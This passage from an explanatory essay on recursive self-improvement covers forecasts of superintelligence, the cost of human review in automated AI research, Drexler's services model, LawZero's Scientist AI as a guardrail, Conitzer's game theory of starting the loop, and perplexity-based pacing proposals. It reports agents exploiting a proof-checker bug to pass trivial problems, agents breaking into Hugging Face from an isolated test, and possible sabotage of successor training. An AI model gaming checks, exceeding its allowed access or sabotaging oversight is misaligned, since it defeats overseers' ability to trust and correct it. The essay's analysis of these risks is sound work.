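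The best reply is that self-improvement may not have to reach an extreme outcome to matter for safety. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak one is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change what models can do in ways that matter for safety. A system could also be superintelligent without surpassing the best people by as much as they surpass a mouse, which is the gap Chalmers had in mind.

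### Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption and experience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world at roughly the speed of earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet. According to *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement*, they expect slow adoption and physical barriers to progress even if recursive self-improvement occurs. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. On this view, AI's effects depend on how people put it to use, which takes time and real-world experience.

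The evidence on adoption so far supports them. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. There are also physical barriers. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, accept that experiments on living things, economies or the weather have to run in real time when no simulation is precise enough.

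But the research loop doesn't need other companies to adopt AI, because it depends on only a narrow set of capabilities. Slow adoption would reduce the revenue available for chips, but an AI company could still have a superintelligent system long before most firms had changed how they work. Slow adoption is therefore a better argument against rapid economic change than against superintelligence.

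Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about people working with AI already has an exception in advanced chess. Gwern describes how mistakes by the human partners increasingly decided games, so a person could make a strong program play worse. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as the point when a system does virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. Nobody has shown that a system can do this when running a business or a research programme, so the claim stands for most work.

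### Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas on societies of agents

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues against the picture of a single enormous mind that improves itself. It argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let people coordinate over longer periods than any one person could. A Sumerian scribe could run a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the wider economy. The paper predicts that intelligence will grow "like a city", with the next leap coming from billions of people working with even larger numbers of AI agents.

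Their main evidence about AI comes from a study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models wrote out their reasoning as something like a debate, using different points of view to question and check one another. After prompting and amplifying this kind of conversation, the researchers concluded that it explained the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, but the behavior becomes more common when training rewards only correct answers.

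The finding suggests that debate improves reasoning, but the debate took place inside one model, so the finding is poor evidence against the possibility of a single powerful system. The historical argument doesn't imply that growth will be slow. Human societies took centuries to grow, while an agent can copy itself, give the copies different subtasks and combine the results. Evans and colleagues therefore dispute what superintelligence would look like more than whether it could arrive.

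Their emphasis on variety is a more serious problem for a workforce of copies, which would share the same blind spots. In an online exchange about *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini argued that copying one excellent engineer would still be better than hiring more people, because each further hire would tend to be less able. The first few copies would probably add almost as much as the original, but he had no evidence about the ten-thousandth.

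### Four routes beyond human-level AI

Genewein and colleagues make the positive case. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Their standard for artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is much higher. It would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. They describe four routes from one to the other, which could operate together:

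1. Developers keep scaling up computing power, data and models.
2. Researchers find a new paradigm, such as an architecture that needs far less data.
3. Many human-level agents form organisations or markets that can do more than any single member.
4. AI systems improve the next generation of AI systems.

They divide the fourth route into three forms, by analogy with human evolution. In the genetic form, AI improves its own code and hardware. In the cultural form, AI produces proofs, tools and other data that later systems learn from. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from its own games, with no change to its design. In the cooperative form, agents specialise, which frees resources to run more agents. Improvement could therefore continue for a while even if researchers ran out of ideas for better designs.

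A system that only matched people in ability would still have large advantages over them. A company could copy it along with everything it had learned, while a human expert takes decades to train. It could think faster on faster hardware and read several books in seconds. Copies could share what they learned without teaching one another. They could also coordinate in ways that people can't. For example, an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management.

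These advantages grow with the supply of computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much hardware, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. If that continued, and nothing else competed for the hardware, a company that could run 1,000 human-level systems could run a million three years later. Keeping up the pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Tenfold yearly growth in computing power would multiply the number of AI systems doing research by 18 in about 15 months.

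This is a strong argument that AI would not stay at human level for long once it had reached that level in everything. It is weaker for today's systems, which are far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. A million copies of a system with poor judgment would still have poor judgment. Genewein and colleagues themselves say it is an open question how much more a group of similar models can achieve together than separately.

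Automated researchers could try to close the gap, but two of the bottlenecks that Genewein and colleagues discuss might stop them. The first, which they call the abstraction barrier, is that models learn mostly from concepts people have already formed and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. They suggest that a model trained only on writing from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. The proofs of 2026 don't settle whether models can form such concepts, because solving a problem that people have already stated is different from inventing a concept like force. Even if the barrier limited every individual system, large groups of systems might still surpass human organisations.

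The evaluation problem may be harder to avoid. To improve a system, developers or other AI systems must be able to tell when it has got better, and nobody knows how to measure general ability far above the human level. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which agents tried to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a difficult problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, although some agents objected and eventually staged a boycott. Developers can fix a proof checker, but they have nothing comparable for checking a legal strategy or a business plan. Faster AI research could therefore produce systems that far surpass people in mathematics and programming but are still unreliable in much other work.

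## Whether the loop needs autonomous agents, and what it does to human control

An AI system could be unreliable at most jobs and still do a great deal of AI research. The company running it decides how closely people supervise that research, but the faster the system works, the more supervision slows it down.

### The cost of human approval

For each AI experiment, someone has to write the code, start the run, notice and fix any crashes, and decide what the result means for the next experiment. A system that can do only one of these steps leaves the rest to people, so a company that wants to automate research has good reason to build agents.

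It also has good reason to let them work without approval. Suppose developing a new model takes 100 experiments, one after another. An agent spends two days on each experiment, and a person then spends a day reviewing the result before the next one starts. The table shows the total time before and after the agent becomes ten times as fast.

| | Agent takes 2 days | Agent takes 0.2 days |
|---|---|---|
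| A person reviews every experiment | 300 days | 120 days |
| Nobody reviews them | 200 days | 20 days |

Dropping the reviews makes the slow agent's project 1.5 times as fast and the fast agent's project six times as fast. Gwern's argument about checking drafts applies here too, but dropping the reviews also shortens the generation time, so the company gains in every round of the loop.

As a compromise, people could review only every tenth experiment, which would bring the total to 30 days. They could also review each experiment while the agent carries on, which would cause no delay. But the agent would finish five more experiments during each review, all of which might build on a mistake, and the company would need five reviewers to keep up.

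Approval can also become a formality. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer worries that people will stop understanding the steps they approve and let the process continue because the AI argues it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple system, researchers will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman one.

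The loop therefore favours agency and autonomy. It doesn't require initiative, since an agent could run all 100 experiments without doing anything outside its assigned project.

### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that the loop does not need an agent that improves itself. Developers can automate the many tasks of AI research with separate systems that each do a limited job. One might propose network designs, another write training code, and a third look for faults. Better systems would help developers improve all the others. Drexler calls the end point comprehensive AI services, a pool of systems that can do nearly any task, including developing new services. Some of these services would be agents, but agents would not drive progress.

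Drexler also separates learning from doing. A company can release a fixed version of a system, collect data from thousands of copies, and use the data to train the next version centrally, so no copy has to modify itself. This is close to how companies develop models today. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference series, Drexler correctly expected developers to be quick to use each new technique in further AI research.

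People could participate in the research, which may slow it down. They could guide it by setting objectives and assessing results. Or they could monitor it, for example by watching where information and computing resources go, and step in when something looks dangerous. Drexler argues that people can guide and monitor the research from outside the loop without delaying it. He adds that basic research need not affect the outside world directly, because it produces things like algorithms and training methods.

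He is right that watching takes little time, but stepping in takes more, and a monitor may notice a problem only after several more experiments have built on it. Research is also hard to keep separate from the outside world. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be taking an isolated test.

A pool of services could probably run the loop, but something has to choose the next service based on the last result. If a person does this, that person limits how fast the loop can run. If an AI system does it, the pool plans and acts over many steps, so it has agency even if none of its parts has much. The pool could still have a narrow goal, such as making one training method 10% cheaper within a fixed budget, and some services could check the work of others. Drexler's model is therefore more useful for limiting what automated researchers pursue than for avoiding agency.

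Drexler expected general-purpose agents to be harder to build and riskier than services, and no more valuable. But so far developers have mostly used the same general models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, which saves them from building a separate system for each task. Drexler also accepts that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

Drexler's most practical suggestion concerns how to train an AI that proposes plans for people to approve. If training rewards the AI for good results, it also rewards persuasion, because a plan has no results unless someone accepts it. Suppose a careful plan would be worth 10 but has a 50% chance of acceptance, while a flashier one would be worth 6 and is certain to be accepted. Their expected results are 5 and 6, so training favours the flashier plan. Drexler would instead score each plan by how well it would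 work *if* someone accepted it. The scores are then 10 and 6, and the AI gains nothing by being persuasive. But he warns that competition may still favour systems whose advice is appealing.

### Scientist AI

LawZero's Scientist AI is an attempt to build a capable system that has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. In simplified form, the probability it gives to an answer is

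P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data),

summed over the theories. Theories that explain the data better generally count for more. Training rewards the system for accurate probabilities, whatever people do with its answers.

Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictions are enough to design good experiments. Suppose a training run has failed, and bad data and a bad setting are equally likely causes. One experiment has a 90% chance of succeeding if the data is the cause and a 10% chance if the setting is. Another has chances of 60% and 50%. By the standard measure of information, the first would remove about 53% of the uncertainty about the cause on average, and the second less than 1%. A system can calculate this without having a preference about which explanation is true or what happens next.

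Scientist AI is meant to help build smarter AI systems, so it could contribute to the loop. But someone or something still has to run the experiments. If people do it, research stays slow. If a program repeatedly queries Scientist AI for the most informative experiment and runs it, the two together form an agent, just as a language model becomes one when developers put it in a loop with tools. That agent's aim would be unusually limited, though.

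Scientist AI may be more useful as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. If this check took ten minutes per experiment instead of a day, the fast agent's 100 experiments would take just under 21 days. A company would then have much less to gain by dropping the check, if it trusted the guardrail.

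Bengio and colleagues offer several reasons to trust the system. Its training objective would not depend on its effects on the world. People could also ask the system to predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist, so that it would have no incentive to favor predictions that come true because people hear them. They also expect more computing power to make the system safer, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to that solution. These arguments are mostly theoretical, and in 2026 LawZero still left the question of whether the design "holds up in reality" to a later post.

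The design would have difficulty competing with ordinary agents. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that the design departs significantly from the standard way of training leading models, and that the long-term plan is to train its components from scratch. A company that switched to it would give up much of what it had gained from its existing models. It would give up much less by adding a guardrail to the agents it already uses.

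Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose a compromise that keeps agents but limits their agency. They would look for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to three traits: how rigid its preferences are, how independently it works and how persistently it pursues goals. They would then strengthen or weaken each pattern, and regulators could set maximum levels. A research assistant, for example, might have high independence but fairly flexible preferences. They have not yet shown that this method works, and reducing persistence would probably make an agent worse at long experiments.

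### How an acceleration would raise risk

An intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades. Chan and colleagues argue that it would also increase the risks from advanced AI, partly by leaving less time to prepare for them. In cybersecurity, AI might speed up attack and defence equally, though organisations would still need time to install fixes. Biology is more worrying. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

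Oversight would also weaken. People who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice problems, and may lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system with a harmful goal could deliberately sabotage the training of its successor, and people might not find out. Accidental flaws could also accumulate. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw that its developers miss. After ten generations, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 18%, however long each generation takes. But if a generation takes a month instead of a year, people have ten months to discover the flaw instead of a decade.

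Chan and colleagues also worry that an intelligence explosion could upset the balance of power. Governments, companies and courts can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A country that started an intelligence explosion might turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and a rival that feared this might attack first. Within a country, leaders who automated the work of the state would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

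Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the outcome might be less severe. AI may far surpass people in a few fields long before it does so generally. Even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technological progress much if experiments, supply chains and regulation still take time. Rivals may catch up quickly enough to preserve the balance of power, and some new capabilities may help defenders more than attackers.

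AI could also speed up safety research, but that research has to keep pace with AI development. Suppose that today each new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and needs 12 months of safety research. If AI makes development ten times as fast and safety research four times as fast, a new generation would arrive about every five weeks but still need three months of safety research, so safety research would fall further behind with each generation.

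Conitzer has a different worry about automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people want. If people hand over all of this research, the last alignment work they do will be building the system that takes it over, and a mistake in that system might go uncorrected. He thinks some automated alignment research would be better than none if the loop starts anyway, but relying on it to keep people safe would be a "Hail Mary" approach.

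### Why a developer might start the loop anyway

Conitzer also uses game theory to ask why anyone would start a process they consider dangerous. Two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start the loop. A player who starts it gains a benefit of 1, but also causes expected damage of *r* to both players. If the damage from two loops adds up, the first player's payoffs are:

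| | Other player starts | Other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Hold back | −*r* | 0 |

Suppose *r* is ¾. If the other player starts, starting gives −½ and holding back gives −¾. If the other player holds back, starting gives ¼ and holding back gives 0. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, so both start and get −½. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both would have done better if neither had started.

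If *r* is instead ¼, both players start and both benefit. If it is 1½, starting harms a player more than it helps, whatever the other player does, so neither starts.

But a second loop may not add to the damage, because the first might already destroy everything the players have. The payoff when both start is then 1 − *r*. With *r* at 1½, a player who expects the other to start should start too, for a payoff of −½ instead of −1½. A player who expects the other to hold back should do the same. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. If a neighbour is going to light candles anyway, not lighting your own won't save the house. He suggests that AI developers could end up in the bad outcome out of habit, because they have all been pushing ahead since the risks were much smaller.

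Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between these two cases. If a second loop adds half as much damage as the first, the same reasoning gives four possibilities:

- If *r* is below ⅔, both players start and both benefit.
- If *r* is between ⅔ and 1, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- If *r* is between 1 and 2, they are in a Stag Hunt.
- If *r* is above 2, neither player has a reason to start.

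The remedy depends on the game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so an agreement needs penalties. In a Stag Hunt, each wants to hold back as long as the other does, so reliable information about the other may be enough. Neither remedy is simple if the players disagree about the risk, because a developer who thinks *r* is ¼ will want to start even if everyone else promises not to.

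Also, in the model, starting the loop is a single decision, whereas real companies automate their research gradually. Conitzer suggests that people could make it a single decision by agreeing on a clear red line.

### Proposals to pace or limit the loop

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, how people oversee the work and what goes wrong. They say existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used for a company's own research or don't specify what to measure. Independent auditors could also test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company. This access would help outsiders check claims like the ones in METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

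Governments could also set conditions for expanding automated research. For example, a company might have to show that its monitoring works, or stay within a limit on how much capabilities can rise in a given period. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

It may be hard to agree on the conditions. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group on this question at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. Its members proposed everything from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks some members were imagining a much stronger version of today's software, some were imagining AI that builds factories and robots by itself, and others were imagining AI whose thinking people could not follow at all. Better cybersecurity would help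 with the first outcome but do little about the last.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a company would cross each limit only after reaching a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that the company was backing away from its plan for fully autonomous AI research by 2028 in favour of people and AI working in "tandem". The company also called for an international body that could slow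 development if necessary.

Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a requirement to show adequate safeguards could delay a company for a long time. But the limits are meant to rise, so much depends on who decides whether the safeguards are adequate. A company that judges its own safeguards will be under pressure to approve them.

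Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. He wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, though he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity.

Perplexity does have an advantage over computing power as a basis for limits. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power alone would miss these efficiency gains.

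However, a cap on perplexity would not stop progress in later training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true at the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially since a cap would push companies to put more effort into later training.

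Publishing these figures also gives rivals some of the information that players in a Stag Hunt need. OpenAI accepted that its figures would show competitors where it stood, and Anthropic then released its own. But perplexity doesn't measure how much research a company has handed over to AI. A company could stay under an agreed limit while letting its agents run more and more of the loop, so companies would also need to report how much of their research they have automated.
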